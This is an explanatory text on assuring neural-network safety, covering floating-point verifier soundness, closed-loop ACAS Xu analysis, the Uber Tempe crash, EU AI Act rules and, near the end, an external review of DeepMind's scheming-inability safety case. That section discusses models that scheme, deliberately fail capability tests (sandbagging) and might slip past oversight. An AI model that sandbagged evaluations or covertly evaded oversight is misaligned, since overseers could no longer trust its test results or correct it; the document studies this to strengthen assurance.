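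Szász and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "sound". A *theoretically sound* verifier gives correct bounds for the network when it is treated as exact equations. A *practically sound* one gives correct bounds for every output the deployed network can produce. They prove that a verifier can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

Szász and colleagues altered a digit classifier so that its behaviour depended on the machine that ran it. One version labelled 98.11 per cent of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11 per cent in single precision. Another changed as drastically on a graphics processor when it received ten images at a time instead of one. They then tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on four such networks. Every verifier missed the harmful behaviour in at least two of the networks.

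Someone had to sabotage these networks, so they do not show how often rounding harms an honestly trained one. They matter most to a developer who buys a network from a supplier and relies on a verifier to decide whether to accept it.

A practically sound proof is possible if the machine always performs operations in the same known order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding as the machine. Developers who want such a proof need to fix the hardware, the software libraries and the number of inputs processed at once, and the safety case should record these choices. Szász and colleagues do not provide a tool that does this.

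Another approach is to verify the program code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) turns networks into plain C code and applies general software verifiers, which can reason about floating-point arithmetic exactly. Half of the verifiers tested gave a notable number of wrong verdicts. The paper's benchmark has since led to fixes for most or all of these errors in most leading tools, but certifying a whole implementation will likely take much longer, according to the paper.

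A proof about C code also needs evidence that the compiler preserves what the code does. Urban and Miné note that under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, results about source code do not count for the compiled program unless the compilation is certified too.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

Verifiers can also be wrong about the exact equations. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) points out that even complete tools are prone to programming bugs and numerical errors, which an attacker can exploit.

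Verifying the verifier itself is rarely feasible, because it is a complex program optimised for speed. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes an alternative in which the verifier produces a proof along with its answer, and a much simpler program checks the proof. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, can produce such proofs for networks with ReLUs and several similar functions.

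A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. To show that no counterexample exists, the tool produces a tree of the cases that come from splitting the ReLUs. If the linear conditions in a case have no solution, the Farkas lemma guarantees that multiplying them by suitable numbers and adding them up gives an obvious contradiction, and those numbers are the proof for that case.

The proof that *k* never exceeds 2.3 for the small network has four cases. In each case, the checker starts with that case's formula for *k* and adds the listed multiples of the limits on *a* and *b*.

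| Case | Limits to add | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *h₁* zero, *h₂* active | 1.51 × (*a* ≥ 0) and 0.77 × (*b* ≥ 0) | *k* ≤ 2.27 |
| Both active | 1.64 × (*a* ≥ 0) and 0.38 × (*b* ≥ 0) | *k* ≤ 2.02 |
| *h₁* active, *h₂* zero | 0.12 × (*a* ≥ 0) and 0.40 × (*b* ≤ 1) | *k* ≤ 0.15 |
| Both zero | None | *k* = 0 |

Each result contradicts *k* > 2.3. The checker only has to multiply, add and confirm that the four cases cover every possibility. If a rounding error led the verifier to a wrong verdict, the sums give no contradiction and the check fails. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) explains that the user then gets a warning, and that another proof-producing solver can supply a replacement for the faulty part.

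The main drawback is the size of the proof, which grows with the number of cases. No known method always gives short proofs, and one may not exist. Finding one would settle whether NP equals coNP, a major open problem in computer science.

The checker has to be reliable too. Marabou's original checker raised some of the same doubts as the verifier because it was a C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, which let them prove properties of the checker, including the Farkas lemma it relies on. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), which describes an earlier version, reports that exact arithmetic avoids rounding errors but makes checking slower.

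Few verifiers offer such proofs. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* notes that they are missing for newer tools that give probabilistic guarantees.

A checked proof also covers only the exact equations. Szász and colleagues stress that verifying a network in exact arithmetic does not solve the deployment problem unless the deployed network also uses exact arithmetic. Developers therefore also need a bound on how far the computed result can differ from the exact one. If they show that rounding changes *k* by at most 0.001, a proof that the exact *k* never exceeds 2.299 guarantees the limit of 2.3 on the robot. An engineer could work out such a bound by hand for a network this small. Jia and Rinard call it "extremely challenging" to find a tight bound for large networks that is sound for both the verifier and the deployed program.

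## From a verified component to a safe system

Kurd and Kelly defined a network as acceptably safe once it meets G2 to G5, so G1 needs no separate evidence in their diagram. In a product, however, the network works with sensors, ordinary software, motors and people, and an accident can happen even if every proof about the network holds. Local robustness is especially far from G1 because it concerns one answer to one input, regardless of whether that answer is right or what the system does with it.

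### From a hazard to a requirement

In the safety process that the National Academies describe, engineers assess how likely and severe each hazard of the whole system is and choose measures against it before they write hardware and software requirements.

One hazard for the delivery robot is hitting a person who walks towards it. Suppose the robot moves at 6 km/h and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and the person walks at 1.4 metres per second. The developers allow the detector one second, or ten frames, to find the person, and the software another tenth of a second to apply the brakes.

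| Part of the encounter | Distance |
|---|---|
| The robot moves while the detector and software react | 1.8 m |
| The robot brakes to a stop | 1.4 m |
| The person keeps walking during all of this | 3.9 m |
| Total | 7.1 m |

The detector therefore has to find the person in at least one of the ten frames it takes while the gap shrinks from 7.1 to about 4 metres. A proof that its answers are stable for people 3 metres away doesn't help, because by then the robot can't stop in time. The requirement also depends on parts of the robot outside the network. If wet leaves halve the braking strength, the total rises to 10.8 metres, and an unchanged detector that met the old requirement may fail the new one.

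Some hazards lead to requirements that robustness does not address. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) analysed SimLingo, a driving model that receives camera images and plain-language instructions. They considered what could happen if any of five system functions failed in each of nine driving situations, such as changing lanes and reversing. For example, the car could obey a passenger's instruction to reverse while people are behind it, so it has to reject dangerous instructions. A robust model that wrongly accepts such an instruction will still accept it when the image changes slightly. Their safety case covers only simulated driving.

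### From single answers to a whole encounter

The safety properties of the ACAS Xu networks are *open-loop*, meaning that each concerns a single run of one network. But ACAS Xu exists to prevent collisions, and whether two aircraft collide depends on a sequence of outputs. Every second, a network gives advice, the drone turns or flies straight, and the new positions of the two aircraft become the next input. *Closed-loop verification* covers the model together with the system it controls and the environment that responds to it.

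Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the 45 networks together prevent collisions at all the speeds they were meant for. They made assumptions that favour the system:

- The other aircraft flies straight at a constant speed.
- The drone also keeps a constant speed, and it follows all advice immediately and exactly, turning at 1.5 degrees per second for a weak turn and 3 for a strong one.
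- The sensors make no errors.

A collision here means a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation. Bak and Tran checked for this condition once a second.

Favourable assumptions weaken a proof of safety, since real aircraft turn and real sensors are noisy. But they make a counterexample more convincing, because a bad sensor or a slow response can't have caused the collision.

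#### Working backwards from a collision

The method starts from every possible collision and looks for a way the aircraft could have got there:

1. Before each run of a network, the system rounds positions to a grid of 500 feet, speeds to steps of 100 feet per second and headings to steps of 1.5 degrees. The networks then have a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer can run them on each one instead of analysing their neurons.
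2. The tool divides all collisions into cells. There are 4 cells for position, 11 for the drone's speed, 12 for the other aircraft's speed, 240 for heading, 5 for the last advice, and 2 for whether the aircraft were already at the same altitude. Multiplied together, they give 1,267,200 cases.
3. For each case, the tool calculates where both aircraft were one second earlier. With a fixed turn rate, this calculation is linear, so the result is exact.
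4. It runs the networks on every rounded state in the earlier set and keeps the states in which they would have given the advice that led towards the collision.
5. It repeats the last two steps until no states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, which is outside the system's range.

If every case runs out of earlier states, the rounded system is safe. If one leads back to a starting position outside the range, the tool replays that encounter with the original networks and without rounding. A collision in the replay is a real counterexample. Otherwise, the tool makes the grid finer and tries again. Bak and Tran proved that this process eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a collision in the original one.

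#### The collisions

The first attempt usually found a collision in less than a minute, and replaying the encounter with the original networks also produced a collision. In one encounter, the system commanded a turn as soon as the other aircraft came within range, but the drone was too slow to avoid it. A longer range might fix this, though the developers would probably have to retrain the networks.

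In a more worrying case, the other aircraft approaches from behind and the drone is already moving out of its path. The system's advice turns the drone back into that path, causing a collision that would not otherwise have happened.

A third encounter lasted 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At that moment the other aircraft passed directly behind the drone, and the input for its direction jumped from −π to π. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause.

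A network can satisfy every open-loop property in encounters like these. The head-on property requires the network to advise a turn when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, but even a turn in the wrong direction satisfies it. The property does not apply to an aircraft coming from behind. An engineer could write a property for that situation, but would have to know which turn is right, which depends on both aircraft's speeds and on the advice in the seconds that follow.

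A local robustness proof would not have revealed the jump at π either. Two aircraft almost directly behind, one slightly to the left and one slightly to the right, are in nearly the same place, but the angles giving their directions are at opposite ends of the network's input range. A proof that covers small changes to one of these inputs therefore doesn't cover the other.

Simulation also missed most of the danger. Earlier researchers had simulated 1.5 million encounters with the networks to estimate the risk of collision. Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of that size under their own assumptions, with both aircraft at the same altitude, and about 17 encounters per batch ended in a collision. In another hundred batches, the aircraft started at different altitudes, and only about seven of the 150 million encounters ended in a collision. The fastest drone in those collisions was flying at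 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

Researchers often judge collision avoidance systems by comparing the number of simulated collisions with and without the system. A system that prevents many collisions can score well on this measure even if it causes a few, as in the encounter from behind.

Bak and Tran did prove safety for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They used a finer grid and checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The proof covers only the rounded system, so developers who wanted to rely on it would have to build the rounding into the aircraft. The speed range is also of little practical use, since 1,000 feet per second is about 680 mph, faster than most drones can fly. The networks come from an early prototype, so the collisions don't show that a current version of ACAS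 Xu is unsafe.

### From the model to the sensors, software and people around it

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself while a human operator supervised. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data. The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away.

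| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
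| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

#### The changing labels

The system never labelled her as a pedestrian. If a trained model assigned the labels, robust training might have made them steadier. But the sensor readings changed as the car approached, probably by far more than the small radius that robust training covers.

A consistent label could also have been dangerous. The software treated any object labelled "other" as stationary, so if it had given the woman that label throughout, it would have ignored her until she reached the car's lane.

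#### The discarded history

The software used an object's label and earlier positions to predict where it would go. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using those positions, so it treated a woman who had been crossing the road for several seconds as a new object with no known movement. Robust training could have made the label change less often, but the software would still have ignored the earlier positions each time it did. Uber later changed the software to keep using them after a label changes.

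Even a correct label might not have been enough, because the software did not give pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It might still have predicted from their speed that they would cross, but only if it kept recognising them as pedestrians. The company's own staff could have pointed out this gap in the requirements, since operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks.

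An accurate prediction would have been useful even 2.6 seconds before the impact, when the label first changed to "bicycle". By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was then still about 50 metres from the point of impact. Uber's software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly it could build up, but within these limits the car needed about 42 metres to stop.

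#### The delay before braking

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car could no longer stop in time. It then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that, the software still did not brake hard, because Uber had designed it to do so only if braking could prevent the collision entirely. Instead, it sounded a warning and planned a gradual slowdown.

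The car hit the woman at about 39 mph. By the same rough calculation, immediate braking within the software's limits would have lowered the impact speed to between 30 and 35 mph. If the braking had built up as quickly as Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been below 25 mph.

Robust training could not have removed the delay. A detector with fewer false alarms might have made the delay unnecessary, but robust training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, so it could have caused more false alarms.

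#### The operator

Uber relied on the operator to notice emergencies and take over, but the software did not alert her when it began to suppress braking. She was looking down for about five of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and it named her distraction in its statement of probable cause.

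It also blamed Uber for doing too little about *automation complacency*, in which people stop watching a machine because it usually works. In the autumn before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. Robust training doesn't address these problems, and a more reliable system might make an operator less attentive.

### When errors occur together

The Uber system's labels were wrong again and again for more than four seconds. Repeated errors matter for the delivery robot too, because it needs only one detection in ten frames. Suppose its detector misses a person in 1 per cent of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all ten is

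0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰

If one cause affects all ten frames, so that the detector misses either all of them or none, the chance is

0.01 = 10⁻²

With the same detector error rate of 1 per cent, the robot fails once in 10²⁰ encounters if the misses are independent and once in 100 if they share one cause.

Real detectors lie between these extremes. In a simple model, the chance of a miss depends only on whether the detector missed the person in the previous frame. If *q* is the chance of a miss straight after another miss, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.01 × *q*⁹.

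| Chance of a miss straight after a miss | Chance of missing all ten frames |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent misses) | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 50% | 1 in 51,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 258 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 |

Developers can estimate *q* from video, but the model can still be badly wrong. Suppose one person in 1,000 is carrying a mattress and the detector misses that person in every frame. It misses everyone else in 0.9 per cent of frames, with each miss independent of the others. The overall miss rate is again 1 per cent and *q* is about 11 per cent, so the formula predicts one failure in about 50 billion encounters, but the robot fails in one in 1,000.

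Robust training may reduce misses due to sensor noise, which varies from frame to frame, but the robot already has nine other frames to make up for such a miss. Accidents come from misses that persist across frames, such as repeatedly failing to detect a mattress, and robustness to small changes does little to prevent those.

The same problem arises when developers combine different components. If a camera and a range sensor each miss one person in 1,000, the chance that both miss the same person is one in a million if their failures are independent, but heavy rain could affect both. Developers assume independence to avoid testing the one-in-a-million figure directly, which would require about three million encounters without a joint failure.

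### Methods that connect the levels

#### Contracts between components

A *component contract* states what a component guarantees and what it assumes about everything else. For the robot, the contracts could be:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Daylight, a clean lens and a clear view of the person | Reports anyone who comes within 7.1 metres in at most one second |
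| Speed controller | Reports arrive in at most one second | Orders full braking within a tenth of a second of a report |
| Brakes | A dry path | Slow the robot by at least 1 metre per second squared |

Engineers then check that something supports each assumption. The detector's guarantee supports the speed controller's assumption, but no component guarantees a dry path, so the developers must keep the robot indoors in wet weather or design it for weaker braking. At Tempe, the path prediction worked well only if objects kept their labels, and the classifier did not guarantee they would. Writing down both components' contracts could have exposed the mismatch.

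After an update to the detector, the developers need new evidence only for its own contract.

The detector's guarantee is the hardest to support, because nobody can state it in terms of pixels. The evidence for it will usually be statistical and so have all the limits of testing. The guarantee's assumptions also need support. The National Academies point out that if a learned component checks whether a system is within its intended operating conditions, that component will make errors too.

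#### Closed-loop reachability

Most closed-loop tools work forwards. They start with a set of possible states and compute, for each step, a set that contains every state the system could reach. These sets can also include states the system can't reach, and this excess can grow at each step. According to Bak and Tran, forward methods had verified the ACAS Xu networks only for small sets of starting states. An earlier analysis of the simpler Horizontal CAS took 227 processor hours with both speeds fixed. Bak and Tran's backward method proved a rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu system safe at the same two speeds in about a minute, on a machine with many processors.

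Tools can avoid following long sequences of steps by checking a safety certificate, as in VNN-COMP's cersyve problems. If the system starts in a state the certificate marks as safe, and every step from a safe state leads to another safe state, the system stays safe however long it runs. The largest cersyve problem had only six state variables. A camera image has thousands of values, so these results do not extend to a robot that steers by camera.

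#### Probabilistic models of perception error

Developers can replace the camera and detector with a model of their errors. For each true situation, the model gives the probability that the detector misses a person or reports the wrong position. A tool combines these probabilities with the robot's movement to calculate the probability of a collision. The formula with *q* is a very simple version, and a more realistic one would let the miss rate depend on distance, light and what the person is carrying.

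This approach allows for errors in perception and calculates how much they matter. It also shows developers which errors to reduce first. But the probabilities come from test data, so a cause that never appeared in the tests is missing from the result.

In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) examine the gap in assurance between AI-based systems and conventional safety-critical systems. They expect that extending conventional methods and combining them in one framework could narrow the gap, but do not claim that it would close the gap entirely.

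### Relying on a simple guard

If the evidence about a network is weak, developers can design the system so that its safety depends on the network as little as possible. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, call this the "safe use of AI", as opposed to "safe AI". Engineers can assure traditional software because they know exactly how it works. They don't have that knowledge of a learned component, so Bloomfield and Rushby would treat it as an untrusted black box and have a separate guard check it during operation. They also want several layers of protection, so that no single failure can cause an accident.

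A guard can be far simpler than the network it checks. A geofence, for example, keeps a drone inside a permitted area by comparing the drone's position with a boundary on a map and taking over if the drone gets too close. It doesn't need to recognise anything in an image, so engineers can verify it with the tools they use for ordinary software. They still have to decide what the drone should do if it loses its satellite signal.

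A verified guard also avoids part of the problem of dependent errors. If it is correct for every input, it works no matter when or why the network fails. With two unverified components, the safety case would need evidence that they don't fail together. Retraining the network doesn't affect the proof about the guard, provided the proof makes no assumptions about the network. The guard may still share a sensor or a power supply with the network, and the safety case has to cover failures of those shared parts separately.

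The car in Tempe had a possible guard in Volvo's own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber had it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse. The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of safety.

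Uber and Volvo had considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not resolve conflicting commands. Uber later changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system has priority. Adding a guard therefore creates new connections that engineers have to verify.

Volvo's system also had to recognise people, and nobody knows how to build a fully verifiable guard for this task. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that perception is difficult without AI, so the guard may need AI too. They suggest making it different from the main system. But two networks that learned from similar images may both miss the person with the mattress, so the developers again need evidence about dependent errors. For hazards like this, they must still verify what the network has learned, even with a guard.

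Developers can reduce how much a guard needs to recognise. A slow robot can stop for anything its range sensor detects, but a car at 45 mph needs much more distance to stop, and braking hard for every harmless object would create new hazards. The National Academies suggest that a car slow down when it cannot identify an object ahead, which gives it more time and a better view. At Tempe, the changing labels could have been a reason to slow down, but each time the software changed the label to "other", it treated the object as stationary.

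Language models are harder to guard because they often provide most of a system's function. Bloomfield and Rushby expect that checking them will usually require more AI, although traditional software can check the results of some tasks. For example, a small program can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language, regardless of who or what wrote it. It is hard to specify a correct result for an assistant that handles correspondence or carries out research, so developers cannot yet say what a simple guard should check.

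## Judging the finished safety argument

A regulator, auditor or hired reviewer from outside the project eventually has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. They need to know what the rules require and how to test an argument written by people who already believe its conclusion.

### What current rules ask for

#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, reserves its main safety requirements for *high-risk* systems. Such systems include those for listed uses, such as remote biometric identification, and AI that serves as a safety component in products EU law already regulates. As of October 2026, the requirements do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment from July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, partly because the technical standards for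 compliance were late.

Article 9 requires the provider of a system to look for known and reasonably foreseeable risks throughout the system's life and take measures against them (European Commission, *Article 9*, text as of 27 July 2026). The remaining risk must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The provider must also test the system before release against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen in advance. For the delivery robot, the threshold might be that the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000. If the provider chose the threshold after testing, it could declare whatever miss rate it had measured acceptable, even one in 400.

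This comes close to G1, but Article 9 does not specify what level of risk is acceptable or who decides. It also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A reviewer who works from Article 9 alone could approve a file as complete even if it omits a hazard nobody knows how to reduce. A safety case for G1 has to include that hazard, because it might be the reason not to release the robot.

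Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The table compares the goals with Article 9 and with the European Commission's *Article 15*, which gives the wording before the 2026 amendment.

| Requirement | Nearest goal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable remaining risk (Article 9) | G1, and G5 for each hazard | How much risk is acceptable |
| Appropriate accuracy, declared in the instructions for use | G2 | What counts as a right answer, and how many are enough |
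| Resilience to errors and faults in the system or its environment | G4 | Which faults, and how severe |
| Measures against adversarial examples, where appropriate | G4, small disturbances | The radius and the way of measuring change |
| Measures against manipulated training data, where appropriate | G4 and G3 | Whether tests are enough or a proof is necessary |
| Control of feedback loops in systems that keep learning | G3 | Whether updates preserve earlier right answers |

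A local robustness proof directly supports only the requirement on adversarial examples. The Act uses "robustness" more broadly than most machine learning papers do. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) conclude that robustness and cybersecurity both require resilience against disruptions to performance. A proof about pixel changes of up to 8/255 does not cover a disruption such as mud on the lens.

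The Act deals with learning after release in two ways. Article 15 requires providers to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. For example, the robot could label cyclists as background and then train on its own labels. But a detector that stops recognising people in wheelchairs after learning from snow images has no feedback loop, so only the general duty to perform consistently throughout the life cycle would apply to it. The Act also relies on monitoring after sale, which a recital describes as key to addressing risks from systems that keep learning. Monitoring can reveal a bad update once the robots are using it, whereas under G3 developers would rule it out beforehand.

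Under the amendment, an AI system counts as a safety component only if the provider defines its intended purpose as preventing or reducing risks to people or property. Convenience and performance optimisation do not count. If the robot's developers describe the speed network as a tool for faster deliveries, a reviewer should check whether the robot also relies on it to slow down near people.

The Act applies to most systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the new dates. The reviewer of an older robot may therefore have to decide whether retraining its detector is a significant change.

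A delivery robot would probably fall under the EU's machinery rules. The amendment requires the European Commission to write the high-risk requirements into those rules by 2 August 2028, so the robot's developers would have to follow the new text once it appears.

#### Aviation, road vehicles and autonomous products

Aviation has a similar arrangement. The amendment requires future aviation rules on AI safety components to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. In its 2024 concept paper, which covers machine learning models that finish learning before use, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also asks applicants to analyse the stability of the learning algorithm. This is closer to the predictability part of G3 than anything in Article 15, but it is guidance and not law.

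For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) addresses unsafe behaviour of the whole vehicle caused by its AI components. ISO describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to support a claim that no unreasonable risk remains. ISO's summary of the draft also lists safety requirements, data quality, measures to control failures, and evidence for an argument about the overall system.

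This goes well beyond robustness, though the document does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks. In February 2026 ISO gave the document the stage code 90.92, which means it is due for revision, so a developer who cites it should name the edition.

UL 4600 goes furthest in asking for a system-level argument, because its central requirement is a safety case. It covers vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. The third and latest edition added trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case and calls for design teams to add to its lists. A reviewer therefore can't conclude that a robot is safe just because its developers have dealt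 with every listed item.

Engineers still use this edition of UL 4600. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) combines it with the newer ISO 5083 because older car standards, including ISO 26262, are insufficient for highly automated vehicles.

None of these documents treats robustness as enough, but they don't provide methods for building the system-level argument they call for. The National Academies found little in research, standards or engineering practice about evaluating learned components once they are part of a product. They also suggest that properties other than robust classification may matter more for safety. A reviewer should therefore expect much stronger evidence about the model than about the system around it.

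### A review, step by step

Tim Kelly, co-author of the 2003 goals, also proposed a method for reviewing safety cases, which the GSN standard uses. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) lists the method's four stages. The reviewer works out what the argument is, checks the notation, checks that the argument is complete enough to judge, and then tries to defeat it.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, carried out a more detailed review of a real example. In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind had published a safety case about the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developers did not intend. The argument had two premises:

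- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic *situational awareness*, which roughly means knowledge of what it is and where it is running.
- The model lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both premises are true, the model can't cause severe harm. The reviewers therefore had to find out what the terms meant and whether the premises were true.

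#### Is the top claim tied to a decision?

A safety case should state which decision it supports, because that determines how strong the evidence has to be. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used its safety case to decide on releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro or had published it as research. The company cited the safety case in the model's official description, but its safety framework described its approach to misalignment as exploratory. Barrett and colleagues applied the standard for a deployment decision. If the safety case was only research, its missing engineering documents matter much less.

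The top claim was that "AI model X" could not do severe harm in "deployment Y", whether or not it was misaligned. X and Y were placeholders. The paper did not define severe harm, so the reviewers had to define it themselves as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The claim was also stronger than the paper's summary, which called the models "almost certainly incapable" of such harm.

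Most of the paper discusses harm through scheming, but the claim was not limited to scheming. Phuong explained the intended claim before the review began. As the reviewers understood it, Google DeepMind deliberately worded the claim broadly because it assumed that human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. On that reading, the claim matches the authors' intention but depends heavily on the evidence about oversight.

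For the delivery robot, the claim "The robot is safe" would be just as hard to review. A reviewer can see what the evidence has to cover if the claim is "Version 4.2 is acceptably safe to deliver parcels on these campus paths in dry daylight until the next software update."

#### Do the hazards come from a model of the system?

A *system model* describes the parts of a system and how they interact. Barrett and colleagues found none in the safety case, so they could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and safeguards. They also found no description of the setting, so "internal deployment" could mean use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom run services with billions of users.

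The reviewers looked for hazards themselves. In one of their scenarios, an engineer lets a coding assistant change the settings of a live service. The changes pass the automatic checks and a colleague approves them, but under normal variations in demand they cause a failure that spreads to payment companies, airlines and hospitals. The assistant needs only the ability to write and modify code, though stealth and situational awareness might help.

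This affects the first premise, which determines how much the developers have to show.

| What severe harm requires | What the developers must show |
|---|---|
| Both stealth and situational awareness | That the model lacks one of them |
| Either of them alone | That the model lacks both |
| Neither | Something other than a lack of these abilities |

The safety case assumed the situation in the first row, but the scenario belongs in the last row, where tests of stealth and awareness cannot establish safety however good they are. The scenario is hypothetical, but the reviewers considered it moderately plausible unless the company had further safeguards.

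They also gave historical examples of faulty software causing large losses. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and one estimate put the losses in the UK alone at more than $2 billion. In 2012 faulty trading software at Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

The reviewers used these cases against a claim supporting the first premise, that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. CrowdStrike is a good counterexample, because employees caused the damage without hiding anything. Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion. Both cases were accidents, so they don't show how easily a scheming model could evade oversight, but the top claim did not exclude accidents.

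#### Does each piece of evidence support its goal?

The safety case concluded from test results that the models lacked certain abilities. Barrett and colleagues divided this inference into three questions: whether the tests represent the ability, whether the model clearly did badly on them, and whether the result also holds in real use.

They judged that the evidence moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the two abilities on these tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in deployment. The model might have had an ability without using it, or might have deliberately done badly on the tests, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

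To judge the strength of evidence, the reviewers asked how much more likely the result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They gave no figures because any figures would have been highly subjective, but invented ones show how the method works. Suppose a model without the ability fails the tests 95 per cent of the time, and a model that has it and tries its best fails 19 per cent of the time. Failure is then five times as likely if the ability is absent:

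0.95 / 0.19 = 5

Now suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a model with the ability hides it and fails on purpose. The chance that such a model fails rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.595, and the ratio drops:

0.95 / 0.595 = 1.6

In the first case, an initially undecided reviewer would be 83 per cent confident that the model lacks the ability, but in the second, only 61 per cent. More tests of the same kind would not help much if the model could fail them all on purpose. The reviewers mention other approaches that might help, such as studying the model's internal states and using techniques that draw out hidden abilities.

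Another gap the reviewers listed was the lack of proof that the model had not sandbagged. Such a proof may be impossible for a large language model, so a safety case that needs one may have to rely on other safeguards. More generally, the reviewers argued that behavioural tests alone cannot justify a decision with such serious possible consequences. This agrees with the earlier calculation that ruling out a failure rate of one in a billion takes about three billion trials without a failure.

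Ordinary components need the same check. A proof that the robot's detector is stable under small pixel changes does not support the goal "The robot stops for pedestrians in its way". A reviewer who finds the proof listed under that goal should move it to a goal about stability and check what evidence remains that the robot stops.

#### Which doubts remain?

Safety engineers call a reason to doubt a step in the argument a *defeater*. Google DeepMind had already named several in its own paper. The table lists some of those and some that the reviewers raised, with the answers the reviewers suggested.

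| Doubt | Who raised it | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| AI can act faster than humans can oversee it | Google DeepMind | A lower limit on stealth, or better evidence about oversight |
| AI may have more chances to cause harm than a human employee | Google DeepMind | The same |
| The top claim is broader than the evidence | Reviewers | A narrower claim, or arguments about other routes to harm |
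| The setting may give the model knowledge or access it lacks | Reviewers | New limits on both abilities, based on a system model |
| The safety case assumes that oversight works | Reviewers | Records of how well people and monitors catch harmful actions in realistic tests |

Phuong and colleagues considered their own defeaters important but expected the safety case to hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues objected that the paper neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why it was acceptable. The reviewers showed that the published argument did not establish its conclusion, but they did not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

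Doubts about a safety case can also arise after it is written. The safety case was meant to cover the models' immediate successors for four months, but it named no measurable result that would end its validity sooner. Developers were likely to strengthen some of the abilities whose absence the argument relied on, because models that plan well and understand their situation are more useful. A reviewer should ask which test result, model update or change of use would invalidate the safety case, and who would notice.

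#### Who checked independently?

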